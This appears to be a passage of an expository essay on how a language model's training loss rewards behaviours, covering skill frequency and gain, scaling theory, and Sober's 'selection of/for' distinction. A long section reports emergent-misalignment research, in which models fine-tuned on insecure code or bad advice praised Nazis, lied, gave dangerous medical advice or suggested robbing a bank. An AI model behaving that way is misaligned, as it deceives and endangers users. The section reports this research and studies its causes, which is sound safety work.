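A model can lack an ability that would lower its loss, as the path-finding experiments showed. We can still ask how much the loss would fall if the model had that ability. In the objective's sense, a behaviour is trained for to the extent that having it would lower the expected loss on the training distribution.

Let M₊ be a model with behaviour b, and M₋ a model that lacks it but is otherwise the same. The degree to which b is trained for is then

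$$R(b) = L(M_-) - L(M_+) = f \cdot g$$

where f is the frequency, the share of tokens for which the behaviour changes the prediction, and g is the gain, the average fall in loss on those tokens. Since g is an average, the behaviour may make some predictions worse and still have a positive gain.

In a corpus where one token in a million is the answer to a one-digit sum, such as the "5" in "2 + 3 = 5", a model that gives each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1 has a loss of ln 10, or 2.3 nats, on those tokens. If the model instead adds correctly and gives the answer a probability of 1, its loss on them is zero. Learning addition therefore lowers the average loss by 2.3 millionths of a nat. Predicting commas slightly better, so that the loss fell by 0.001 nats on one token in ten, would lower the average more than forty times as much.

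### Which model lacks the behaviour?

The definition needs a model without the behaviour to compare against, and usually there are several candidates. For the one-digit sums, the gain depends on what the other model does instead of adding:

| What the model does instead of adding | Loss on the answer (nats) | Gain from adding (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Gives all 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary the same probability | 10.82 | 10.82 |
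| Gives the ten digits the same probability | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| Gives each digit the frequency with which it occurs as an answer | 2.15 | 2.15 |
| Narrows the answer down to three digits | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Recites the answer from memory | 0 | 0 |

The third row assumes that the 55 sums with a one-digit answer are equally common. The second row is a reasonable baseline for a model partway through training, which has processed enough sums to predict that a digit comes next but can't yet add.

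The last row has a gain of zero because "addition" can mean either giving the right answer or working it out by a general procedure. As with the toy corpus, memorising every answer is enough to bring the loss to zero. If a model had both the memorised answers and the procedure, a researcher could disable either one without changing the loss, and might wrongly conclude that neither was trained for. The definition is therefore safer to apply to a model's outputs than to the mechanism that produces them.

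In practice, researchers can compare a model with an earlier copy of itself, a smaller model, or a copy with a component disabled, but none of these differs from the original in exactly one behaviour. An earlier copy is worse at many things, and disabling a component may damage other abilities that depend on it. In principle, researchers could also retrain the model under a ban on addition, but it might then learn another way to predict the digits, which would make the measured gain smaller.

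The gain can be large even when the current updates are small. Once a model gives the right answer a probability close to 1, the slope of the loss is close to zero, so training on more sums hardly changes the parameters. Addition is still trained for, because a model that lost the ability would again have a loss of 2.3 nats on these tokens.

When two skills contribute to the same prediction, how much each lowers the loss depends on whether the model has the other. Suppose that one skill recognises that a digit comes next, and the other, addition, determines which digit. A model with neither has a loss of 10.82 nats, and recognition alone lowers this to 2.30. Addition alone leaves the loss at 10.82, because the model can't tell when a sum has come up. Addition therefore lowers the loss by 2.30 nats in a model that can recognise sums and by nothing in one that can't. If a researcher removes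 each skill separately from the complete model, the loss rises by 10.82 nats without recognition and by 2.30 without addition. These rises add up to more than 10.82 nats, the amount by which the two skills together lower the loss.

### A tiny share of the loss, but millions of examples

A change of 2.3 millionths of a nat would not be visible on any graph of a model's loss. If the overall loss is about 2 nats, the sums account for roughly a millionth of it, which suggests that training barely rewards addition.

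But suppose that the developers train the model on ten trillion tokens, which contain ten million answers to one-digit sums. For each answer, the training program compares the model's prediction with the correct answer and updates the parameters accordingly. Radford and colleagues tested GPT-2 on CoQA, a question-answering dataset that they say has more than 127,000 training examples, though that figure includes the questions set aside for development and testing (Reddy, Chen and Manning, 2018). Anyone who trained a model on CoQA would say that they had explicitly trained it to answer questions about a passage. The sums outnumber all the questions in CoQA by about 80 to 1.

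The comparison is somewhat unfair to CoQA, because its questions concern thousands of different passages, whereas there are only 55 one-digit sums with a one-digit answer. Each sum therefore occurs about 180,000 times in the ten trillion tokens. But that repetition makes it even stranger to say that nobody trained the model on these sums.

Both descriptions are true because they measure different things. "Barely rewarded" refers to the sums' share of the loss, which stays the same however long training lasts. "Heavily supervised" refers to the number of sums, which grows with the amount of text. If the developers had stopped after ten million tokens, the model would have seen only about ten sums. If each update averages the gradient over four million tokens, a typical update includes four sums, which have very little influence on it, but there are 2.5 million updates.

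Addition's share of the loss matters more if the model's parameters can't hold every useful skill, because addition then has to compete with the others for room. The number of sums matters more if the model has plenty of room but needs a certain number of examples to learn addition.

### The loss as a sum over skills

Wei's weighted average applies the same calculation to every task at once. A task's weight corresponds to its frequency, and the fall in its loss corresponds to the gain. In his blog post, each task has a weight of 10⁻¹⁰. If the loss on one task fell by ten nats, the overall loss would fall by a billionth of a nat, so it would take a billion such improvements to lower the overall loss from 4 to 3.

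Wei's slides *Scaling paradigms for large language models* give a more realistic version, with unequal weights and accuracy in place of loss. The illustrative weights are 0.005 for knowledge, 0.002 for grammar, 0.0001 for mathematics, and 0.000001 each for sentiment analysis and spatial reasoning. If a model went from getting no mathematics right to getting all of it right, its overall accuracy would rise by 0.01 percentage points. The same improvement in all five tasks would add only 0.71 points, so a model whose accuracy rises from 70% to 80% must be improving at many other tasks. Wei uses this to explain why language models surprised people even though their overall performance was predictable. A model can go from very poor to excellent at a task with a tiny weight without visibly changing the overall curve.

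Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, developed a similar picture into a mathematical theory. They suppose that predicting text requires a long list of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. A model either has a quantum or lacks it. Some quanta are more useful than others for lowering the loss, and a well-trained model learns the most useful first. Their third hypothesis is that the frequencies follow a power law, so that the k-th quantum helps on a share of tokens

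$$p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

where α is a positive constant. Suppose that each quantum lowers the loss from b to a on the tokens where it helps. A model that has learned the first n quanta then has an average loss of

$$L_n = a + \sum_{k>n} p_k\,(b-a), \qquad \text{so that} \qquad L_n - a \propto n^{-\alpha} \text{ approximately}$$

The sum adds up frequency times gain over all the quanta the model still lacks. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent α of about 0.083 for the Pythia models. At that value, the thousandth quantum helps about 1,800 times less often than the first, and doubling the number of quanta removes only about 6% of the loss above a. The theory therefore explains how the average loss can fall slowly and smoothly while the model acquires individual skills abruptly.

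Because the gain, b − a, is the same for every quantum in this derivation, usefulness depends on frequency alone. If the gains differ, the order should depend on frequency multiplied by gain. A skill that saves 2.3 nats on one token in a million lowers the loss more than one that saves 0.01 nats on one token in ten thousand, although the second applies a hundred times as often.

Capacity and data are also separate limits in the model. If every quantum takes up C parameters, a network with N parameters has room for about N/C of them, and a rare quantum may be left out because more common ones fill the network. If a network needs to see τ examples of a quantum to learn it, a corpus of D tokens is enough when D·p_k is at least τ. For the one-digit sums, D·p_k is ten million, so addition could easily meet the data requirement and still be left out of a small network.

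Michaud and colleagues tested the theory on an artificial dataset of 500 subtasks. Each example was a string of bits, some of which indicated the subtask. The network had to say whether the sum of three bits, chosen for that subtask from a hundred, was odd or even. A network that can't solve a subtask can only guess, so solving it lowers the loss by ln 2, or 0.69 nats, on each of its examples. The subtasks' frequencies followed a power law, with some much more common than others. Networks learned them roughly in order of frequency, and the loss on each subtask dropped suddenly while the average loss declined smoothly.

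Real text isn't neatly divided into subtasks. The researchers examined about ten million tokens with Pythia models of several sizes. On some tokens the loss dropped at one particular size, but on most it improved at several, which suggests that several quanta contribute to each of those predictions. They call such tokens polygenic, after traits that depend on many genes. As with recognition and addition earlier, there is no unique way to divide the gain on a polygenic token among the skills.

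They also tried to find quanta in the smallest Pythia model by grouping tokens whose losses had similar gradients, on the assumption that similar gradients indicate similar mechanisms. Many of the groups made sense, including one in which the model was continuing a sequence of numbers. The group sizes fell off with an exponent of about −1.24. The theory predicted −1.08, but the researchers estimated their method's uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is weak support for the power law. They thought their riskiest assumption was that everything a model learns comes in discrete units, and they acknowledged that the quanta might depend on one another. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) obtains a power law from an assumption about the barriers a network has to overcome during training, without assuming a power law for the frequencies.

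Michaud and colleagues suggest that, if the theory is right, one could forecast an ability by estimating how often it would help to predict the training text. For addition, this would mean counting the sums in the text. It is much less clear how to count the tokens that good judgement, for example, helps to predict.

### Rare skills are not always slow to learn

With plain gradient updates, a skill that comes up a tenth as often takes roughly ten times as long to learn. But in *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on two odd-or-even tasks, one a tenth as frequent as the other, and the rarer task took only about twice as long. The network made rapid progress on the rarer task only after finishing the common one, a pattern the researchers compare to a row of falling dominoes.

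The reason seems to be how the network is updated. The researchers used Adam, a popular method that rescales the step for each parameter. SignGD, a simpler relative, moves every parameter by the same amount and uses the gradient only to choose the direction. Until the network learns the common skill, that skill has a much larger gradient and determines nearly all the directions. Once the network has learned it, its gradient almost vanishes and the rare skill determines the directions. In a simplified mathematical model with SignGD, the rare skill took at most about twice as long to learn as the common one, no matter how rare it was. Adam's results fell between those of SignGD and plain gradient updates.

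A further simplification treats the movement of the parameters as a resource for which skills compete. If u_i is the share of skill i that the network has yet to learn, and p_i its frequency, then

$$\frac{du_i}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{p_i u_i}{\sum_j p_j u_j + N_0}$$

where η sets the overall speed and N₀ represents movement that benefits no skill, for instance because of noise. Take two skills with frequencies of 0.9 and 0.1, and ignore N₀. The rare skill gets 10% of the movement at the start. By the time the network has learned 99% of the common skill, the rare one gets 87%.

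In the equation, this advantage ends when p_i is much smaller than N₀. Even after the network has learned everything else, it then learns skill i at a speed close to ηp_iu_i/N₀, which is again proportional to the skill's frequency. A skill needed for one token in a million could easily meet this condition. How long a model takes to learn a skill therefore depends on the update method and the amount of noise as well as on the skill's R.

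### The order in which language models acquire skills

The researchers chose the frequencies in these experiments. Nobody knows how often most skills help to predict web text, but researchers can observe when language models acquire them. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (April 2026) reported testing 91 simple tasks on models from four families, with between 410 million and 13 billion parameters. They used copies of each model saved at about 20 points in training. Fifty-three tasks were basic, such as turning "run" into "running", and 38 combined basic operations, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING".

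For each pair of models, the researchers compared the order in which the tasks first reached 80% accuracy. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the same order in both models, and 0 would mean no relation. The correlations averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. The paper refers to nine models and 45 pairs, but nine models make only 36 pairs. The difference comes from a tenth model, a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, which is in the table of correlations but missing from the list.

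Models learned to copy text first, then to make simple changes to strings of letters, and then to find facts in a passage and work out what a pronoun refers to. Logic and general knowledge came later, and arithmetic with several steps was among the last. In 54 of 76 cases, models learned a combined task no earlier than either of its parts. In 19 cases they learned it before one of the parts, and in three before both. All three involved picking out the first letter.

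The agreement between models depends on how one measures it. The average correlation fell to about 0.5, and to below 0.1 for one pair, when the researchers instead recorded the point at which each model reached a fixed fraction of its own best score. They point out that a weak model can reach half of a poor best score very early without being able to do the task, which is a good reason to prefer the fixed threshold. But they also placed all the tasks that a model never learned together at the end of its order. Tasks that nearly every model failed, such as spelling a translated word backwards, would then count as agreement, so the correlation of 0.81 may overstate how similar the order is for skills the models do acquire.

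The results fit the idea that models learn skills in order of usefulness, but they don't confirm it, because the study did not measure how often each skill helps to predict the training text. Two of the models, Amber and Crystal, learned skills in similar orders, with a correlation of 0.87, even though Amber's training text was mostly natural language and Crystal's contained much more code. If the order was determined by how often each skill helps with prediction, the skills must have ranked similarly on that measure in both mixes of text. Alternatively, the order may depend more on how difficult a skill is, or on which other skills it requires.

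Combined tasks also show a limitation of treating skills separately. Very few documents turn verbs into gerunds and then put them in capitals, so the frequency of that exact task must be close to zero. Learning the parts lowers the loss because they are common, and a general ability to combine them may lower it too. The same study provides some evidence for this ability. The researchers predicted how accuracy on a combined task would develop from the learning curves of tasks with similar internal representations. When they used only basic tasks, the average error rose by 0.135 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the combined tasks seem to share something that their parts lack.

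### Are these skills acquired "indirectly"?

One objection is that a model is trained to predict tokens and learns arithmetic only incidentally. Nolfi (2023), in *On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models*, calls this indirect acquisition. He argues that predicting text accurately requires understanding the preceding text, which in turn requires cognitive skills, so training induces those skills indirectly. He compares this to evolution, in which walking and flying developed as a "side effect" of molecules replicating themselves, and to robots that evolved a way to communicate when researchers selected them only for their success at foraging.

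His main example is theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and want. Suppose Anna puts her keys in a drawer and leaves, and Ben moves them to a coat. The story continues, "Anna came back and looked for her keys in the". In nine out of ten such stories the next word is "drawer", and in the tenth it is "coat". A model that doesn't keep track of what Anna knows gives both words a probability of 0.5 and has a loss of 0.69 nats. A model that does can match the true frequencies and has an average loss of 0.33 nats. The gain is about 0.37 nats, compared with 2.3 nats for a one-digit sum. If tokens like this are a little over six times as common as the answers to sums, both skills lower the total loss by the same amount.

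This calculation does not depend on how indirect the skill is. The answer to a sum is itself the next token, whereas a belief about Anna's beliefs affects the next token through several intermediate steps. But addition and grammar, too, can lower the loss only by changing the probability of a token. Either all of these skills are acquired indirectly, or "indirectly" refers to the number of steps between a skill and the prediction it improves. Nolfi treats indirectness as a matter of degree, writing that the more indirectly a skill relates to the task, the less likely a model is to acquire it.

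This last claim is plausible. A skill that takes many steps to affect a prediction may be hard to learn because, as with planning in the path-finding task, training doesn't reward a partly correct method. The distance therefore helps to explain which skills a model acquires, but it doesn't distinguish skills that training rewards from those it doesn't.

"Side effect" suggests this separation, but it is the wrong term for Nolfi's examples. Walking helped animals reproduce, and understanding Anna helps a model predict what she does. Philosophers who distinguish selection of a trait from selection for it would say that both were selected for. Nolfi explains why training works so well by saying that an improvement in a model's skills "always" lowers its prediction error. This is too strong, since some skills never affect the prediction of any training text, but to the extent that it is true,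 the skills are not side effects.

Nolfi also argues that, because models acquire their skills in this way, they are probably limited to the abilities of the people who wrote the text, although they may perform better than any individual. Frequency times gain doesn't imply this limit, because predicting a text can be harder than writing it. For example, a writer can multiply two large primes and write down the product first, followed by the two factors. A model that could factor the product would have a lower loss on the factors than one that could not, even though the writer only had to multiply. People already know about factoring, so the example is compatible with Nolfi's limit, but the loss would fall by the same amount if they didn't.

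## Behaviours the objective does not explain: by-products, unseen prompts and answers that raise the loss

Training doesn't reward everything that a trained model does. A behaviour's frequency times its gain can be zero, either because the behaviour only accompanies a useful one or because it appears only on prompts outside the training distribution. It can also be negative, as when a model correctly answers a question that writers often get wrong. The objective sense of "trained for" excludes all these cases, since a sense that included them would mean only "produced by training".

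### Selection of and selection for

Biologists draw a similar distinction between traits. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, and every animal that inherits one trait inherits the other. *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction* describes an account in which the heart's function is to pump because pumping, unlike the noise, explains why natural selection favoured past hearts.

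The standard terms, "selection for" and "selection of", come from the philosopher Elliott Sober's 1984 book *The Nature of Selection*, and he restates them in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (2008). There is selection for a trait if having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better. There is selection of a trait if the organisms that have it are fitter on average than those that lack it, for whatever reason.

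Sober illustrated the difference with his son's toy (passage reproduced on the blog Hodges' Model, 2017). The toy is a closed cylinder containing balls and a stack of discs, each with smaller holes than the disc above. When someone shakes the cylinder, each ball sinks until the holes are too small for it, and the smallest balls reach the bottom. Balls of the same size have the same colour, and the smallest are black. The toy selects for small balls. There is also selection of black balls, but their colour does not cause them to reach the bottom.

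Jerry Fodor, whom Sober was answering, doubted that biology could have a theory of selection for traits, but he agreed with Sober about the toy. In Fodor's version, round holes let through only round marbles, which all happen to be red. A green round marble would have gone through too. So although redness and roundness always occur together in the batch, the structure of the machine determines which of them matters.

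The same kind of test works for the loss, which depends only on the probabilities the model gives to the actual next tokens in the training text, just as a ball's path depends only on its size. A behaviour produced by training is a by-product if removing it could leave all those probabilities, and therefore the loss, unchanged. In-context learning, for example, would be a by-product if it turned out not to improve the model's predictions.

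### How shared parameters produce by-products

An update on one example can change a model's behaviour on a completely different prompt. Let ℓ(t) be the loss on a training example t, and s(e) the score that the model gives to some token after another prompt e. For a small step,

$$\Delta s(e) \approx -\eta\,\nabla s(e)\cdot\nabla \ell(t)$$

The dot means multiplying the two gradients parameter by parameter and adding the products. If the same parameters influence both s(e) and ℓ(t), the sum is usually not zero, so the score changes even if e never occurs in training.

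Consider a model with two adjustable parameters, a and b. Its score for writing insecure code, when a user asks for a program, is a + b. Its score for giving a harmful reply to a chat message is a alone. A two-option softmax turns each score into a probability. The model starts with a = −5 and b = 3, and the developers train it only on examples of insecure code, until the score for insecure code has risen from −2 to 2. There are many ways to get there:

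| Change in parameters | Probability of insecure code | Loss on insecure code (nats) | Probability of a harmful chat reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12 | 2.13 | 0.007 |
| b rises by 4 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.007 |
| a and b each rise by 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.047 |
| a rises by 4 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.27 |

The last three models have the same loss. Plain gradient updates lead to the one in which both parameters rise by 2, because the slope of the loss is the same for a and b. Harmful chat replies become about seven times as likely, although the training data contains no chat messages and harmful replies do not lower the loss.

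The analogy with evolution fails in several ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* explains that natural selection works on variation within a population, through a struggle for existence. Sober's definitions therefore compare organisms that have a trait with organisms that lack it. A training run usually has only one network, so the model without the behaviour is hypothetical. Each update also changes the network, whereas the toy leaves its balls unchanged.

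The useful behaviour and its by-product are also linked differently than in the toy. The toy's maker could have painted the small balls any colour, but in the two-parameter model both scores depend on the parameter a. The closest biological parallel is pleiotropy, in which one gene affects several traits. *From Toys to Games*, a paper that argues against picturing natural selection as a filter, mentions pleiotropy as a reason why two traits can evolve together when only one helps the organism.

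### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned existing models, meaning they trained them further on a smaller dataset, to write insecure code. The models began to give malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, with "emergent" referring to the spread from a narrow task to much broader behaviour. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes the dataset as 6,000 requests for Python code, each with a reply that contains a vulnerability. The users don't ask for insecure code, and the replies don't warn them about the vulnerability. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the resulting models praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice.

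*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) summarises two controls from the original study. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a legitimate educational purpose. Training on insecure code is therefore not enough to cause the broad change. It also matters whether the request makes the code look like a betrayal of the user.

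Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that bad advice has a similar effect. They generated questions in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, and trained GPT-4o on either correct or incorrect answers. Every set of incorrect answers made the model broadly misaligned on a test of 44 questions, and no set of correct answers did. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

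The fine-tuning loss in these experiments measures only how well the model predicts replies to requests for code, or for advice in one area. A message such as "hey I feel bored" has a weight of zero in that loss, so a malicious answer to it can't lower the loss. Fine-tuning therefore did not train the model, in the sense of frequency times gain, to give such answers.

Fine-tuning on insecure code may still have trained something inside the model that causes the malicious answers. Wang and colleagues decomposed GPT-4o's internal activity into 2.1 million features and looked for those that became more active after fine-tuning. They identified ten that strongly control misalignment, including one they call the "toxic persona" feature. Amplifying it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models less so. If the feature also makes insecure code more likely,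 then strengthening it lowers the fine-tuning loss. Fine-tuning would then select for the feature, as evolution selected for hearts that pump blood, and the malicious chat answers would be a by-product, like the noise a heart makes.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model takes on an evil persona. They took 822 real user prompts that a model could plausibly answer harmfully, and measured each prompt's distance from the average fine-tuning prompt in the model's internal representations before fine-tuning. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. They found no such relation when they instead prompted a model to act out an evil character.

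The figure of −0.73 somewhat overstates the strength of the relation, because it comes from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts and from the network layer that gave the best result, though the relation held across many layers. For three of the four datasets, the closer prompts were also more open-ended, which may have made harmful answers easier to give. But the general pattern is what we would expect from the update formula if prompts with similar representations also depend on similar parameters. Li and colleagues also found that the same material produced much less misalignment as code than as advice, and that changing the format reduced the effect by 52.5% on average.

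Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is an expected form of generalisation. Their conclusion is about what researchers can foresee, not what the loss rewards. Similarly, anyone who knows the toy can predict that the black balls will end up at the bottom, even though the toy does not sort by colour.

### Does the broad change fit the data more cheaply?

If a model could learn to write insecure code only by becoming malicious in general, malice would be necessary for a low loss. Calling the malice a by-product would then be misleading, even though it never affects an answer in the training data. Whether the term fits therefore depends on whether a narrow change could fit the data equally well.

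A broad change seems easier to learn than a narrow one. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) cite Soligo and colleagues, who found the general solution much easier to reach than the narrow one on measures of efficiency and stability. In Zhang and colleagues' own experiments, a lower loss on the fine-tuning data mostly went with more misalignment on other questions. They also trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with various learning-rate schedules, which change the step size during training, and looked for a pair of runs in which the one with the lower loss also behaved clearly better on other questions. They found no meaningful example, and the largest such difference shrank as they tested more questions and answers.

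This shows that changing the schedule doesn't readily produce a narrow solution, but a narrow solution might still have an equally low loss. In the two-parameter model, too, harmful chat replies increase as the loss falls throughout training, because a and b rise together. Yet raising b alone would fit the code just as well. The parameters would move a distance of 4, compared with about 2.8 when both rise. If the developers penalised large changes to the parameters, the shared solution would score better on the penalised objective, but only because of the penalty, since both solutions predict the code equally well.

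Better evidence comes from changing the training data. Dubiński and colleagues mixed the insecure code with chats in which an assistant gives helpful and harmless replies. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to the standard test questions were misaligned, and fewer than 2.1% of GPT-4.1's. They then asked the same questions but told the models to put the answer in a Python string, which resembles the format of the insecure code. With 90% insecure code, the share of misaligned answers rose to 25.0% for GPT-4o and 43.3% for GPT-4.1. With 20%, the rates were still 22.3% and 31.2%.

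In the mixed data, ordinary chat messages have a positive weight, so a malicious reply to one raises the loss. Malicious replies to such messages almost disappeared. But the misalignment remained on chat questions with answers in the form of Python strings, which the data don't contain. A by-product should behave like this, because training removes it only where it raises the loss. The experiment also shows that a model can learn to write insecure code without being malicious in ordinary conversation, although it doesn't compare the losses of a broad and a narrow model on the code.

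The same team got a similar result by training models on a mix of recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison. When a fifth of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when the researchers replaced "road trip" with a fishing trip in the prompt "Hey I feel bored on a road trip", 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

Wang and colleagues reported that training on about 200 harmless examples completely suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code. But Dubiński and colleagues found that misalignment could still appear after 10,000 such examples when prompts had a coding format.

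### New behaviour or old behaviour uncovered?

Giordani proposes instead that fine-tuning on insecure code wears away the model's earlier alignment training and lets the base model's behaviour return. He compared three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the base model, the version trained to follow instructions, and a version further trained on insecure code. In one test, the base model and the insecure-code model gave similar probabilities to a reply that begins "I wish I could kill humans who are dangerous to me", and the instruction-following model gave it a much lower one.

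If Giordani is right, the malicious answers are only partly a by-product. Pretraining text includes villains' speech, and learning to predict it lowers the pretraining loss. Pretraining would therefore have trained the model to produce such speech in the right context. Post-training would then have made it rare in conversation, and fine-tuning on code would have partly reversed that change, so only the behaviour's return would be a by-product of fine-tuning. Anyone who says a behaviour is trained for in the objective sense therefore has to specify which stage of training they mean.

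The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Wang and colleagues repeated their experiments on a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. If malicious answers were what remained once safety training wore off, this version should have given them from the start. Before it was trained on bad advice, it scored only 7% on their measure of misalignment, because of a few narrow problems such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user. It became broadly misaligned only after that training. However, it had been through other post-training, which the bad advice might also have undone. Zhang and colleagues measured how harmful pretrained and misaligned models were on each question and found average correlations of about 0.3 between the two. This suggests that misaligned models inherit some of their harmfulness from pretraining, but it leaves most of the variation between questions unexplained.

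### Causing a behaviour and rewarding it

Someone might object that the objective is still responsible for by-products. The loss on insecure code determined the updates that produced the malicious answers, and without that loss the model would have kept answering politely.

All of this is true, but it shows only that the objective was a cause. Shaking the toy also causes black balls to reach the bottom. Evolving Thoughts' *Does teleology hang on in Venice* quotes Sober's slogan that "'selection of' does not imply 'selection for'". The objective sense depends on whether the behaviour itself helped lower the loss.

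The difference matters to anyone who wants to remove the behaviour. Removing a model's ability to add raises the loss, and further training on the same text will tend to restore that ability. In the two-parameter model, a developer could lower a by 2 and raise b by 2, which would remove the increase in harmful replies without changing the loss on code. Such a change may be very hard to find in a real network, but it wouldn't have to raise the loss.

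By-products also depend on the network and its earlier training, so the loss alone can't explain them. If the score for a harmful chat reply had depended on a third parameter, c, instead of on a, training on the same code with the same loss would not have affected chat.

### Prompts unlike the training text

A prompt that never appears in the corpus has a weight of zero, so the loss is the same whatever the model answers to it. If every sum in the corpus is in digits, for example, a model that correctly answers a sum written in words was not rewarded for doing so. In the objective sense, neither admirable nor malicious behaviour on unseen prompts is explicitly trained.

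It is harder to say which prompts have a weight of zero for web text. Most long prompts have never been written word for word before, but they resemble texts that people do write. The definition refers to the training distribution, and a particular corpus is only a sample from it. Suppose a certain type of prompt accounts for one token in 10¹⁵. A model trained on ten trillion tokens would be expected to encounter it 0.01 times. Being good at it would lower the expected loss very slightly, so it counts as trained for to a tiny degree, although very probably no update involved an example. How well the model does on prompts this rare depends on what it has learned from other prompts.

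Even on familiar text, the loss leaves much about a model undetermined. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) compared small models that predicted text equally well but differed in how useful they were for other tasks. The models learned to fill in hidden words, as BERT did, and some of the text came from artificial grammars. For all the text, the researchers could calculate the true probability of each hidden word, so they knew the lowest possible loss and could tell when a model had practically reached it.

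They then gave the models classification tasks, such as identifying a hidden grammatical category, and trained either the whole model or only a new final layer for each task. Three comparisons showed that the loss was not enough to predict the results:

- Models kept getting better at the tasks when pretraining continued after the loss had stopped falling.
- Larger models did better than smaller ones with almost the same loss.
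- Models trained in the ordinary way did better than models with the same loss that the researchers had deliberately trained to transfer badly.

In the second comparison, the larger network could reproduce the smaller one exactly by setting its extra parameters to zero, so it could have the same loss and be equally poor at the tasks. Ordinary training still produced a network that did better on them. Liu and colleagues attribute this to training's tendency to reach flat minima, where small shifts in the parameters raise the loss very little. They proved that updates on small random batches of text favour such minima, and in their experiments the flatter models did better on the tasks.

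These experiments show that models with the same predictions can contain different internal representations, some of which are more useful for later training. The training procedure selected the more useful ones, since the loss did not distinguish between them. The experiments don't directly show how a chatbot responds to a strange prompt. For the artificial grammars, the test sentences came from the same distribution as the pretraining text, and every model had some further training on the task.

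### Correct answers that raise the loss

Suppose that nine-tenths of the texts containing a certain question give the right answer and one-tenth give the same wrong answer, and that nothing earlier in the text indicates which it will be. If a model gives the right answer a probability of p and the wrong one 1 − p, its average loss on the answer is

$$-0.9\ln p - 0.1\ln(1-p)$$

This is lowest when p is 0.9. The table shows what happens to a model that is more confident in the truth:

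| Probability of the right answer | Probability of the wrong answer | Average loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.325 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.470 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.692 |
| 1 | 0 | infinite |

A model that assigns 99.9% probability to the right answer predicts these texts about as badly as one that assigns it 50%. Reliably giving the right answer therefore raises the loss, so pretraining discourages it.

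Training can, however, reward knowing the right answer. Suppose half the texts come from careful writers, who never make the mistake, and half from careless ones, who make it a fifth of the time. A model that recognises which kind of writer it is reading can lower its average loss from 0.325 to 0.250 nats, but only if it knows which answer careful writers give. Training also rewards assigning a probability of 0.2 to the wrong answer when the writer seems careless.

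What users read also depends on how developers turn probabilities into text. If the program always picks the most likely token, a model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 is right every time. If the program draws tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, about a tenth of the model's answers are wrong. Where 60% of writers repeat a misconception, always picking the most likely token produces the misconception every time.

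### When the right answer is improbable text

Models can also get questions with only one possible answer wrong if that answer is unlikely text. *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 on decoding messages in rot-13, a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places through the alphabet. GPT-4 got 51% right when the decoded message was an ordinary sentence, and 13% when it was an improbable string of words. On a task that required moving words such as "the" and "a" to their proper places, its accuracy fell from 83% when the answer was likely text to 2% when it was unlikely.

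They explain this with Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}) \propto P(\text{input} \mid \text{output})\,P(\text{output})$$

The first factor on the right measures how well a proposed message fits the cipher, and the second measures how likely the message is as a piece of text. The second factor matters only when the model decodes imperfectly, because perfect decoding would leave just one message that fits. In one case the correct message said that people's names "were chanted for security reasons", and GPT-4 wrote "changed", which is one letter different. Suppose that "changed" is 1,000 times as likely as "chanted" in that sentence, and that the model's reading of the cipher favours "chanted" by 100 to 1. The probability of "changed" is then about 0.91. If the reading favoured "chanted" by 10,000 to 1, the probability of "chanted" would be about 0.91 instead.

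A model that can't read the cipher perfectly lowers its average loss by relying on what people usually write, because most messages are ordinary sentences. This habit also causes its errors on unusual messages. If the training text contains correctly decoded messages, better decoding lowers the loss, and a perfect predictor would write "chanted". Even a perfect predictor would still reproduce the wrong answers in the previous example.

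McCoy and colleagues also found that accuracy was higher on more common tasks, which fits the idea that frequency affects what a model learns. Rot-13 is over 100 times as common on the Internet as rot-12, although the two are equally hard. GPT-4 got at least half the messages right with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the three most common, and fewer than 3% with any other shift.

The scores are out of date, since the models are from 2023 and 2024 and mostly had to answer without writing out any steps. When GPT-4 worked through the ciphers step by step, its accuracy rose substantially, but it still did better on common shifts and probable messages. All the models had been through post-training, so the experiments don't isolate the influence of pretraining. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that other ways of modelling text would probably have similar effects.

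### People are poor at predicting tokens

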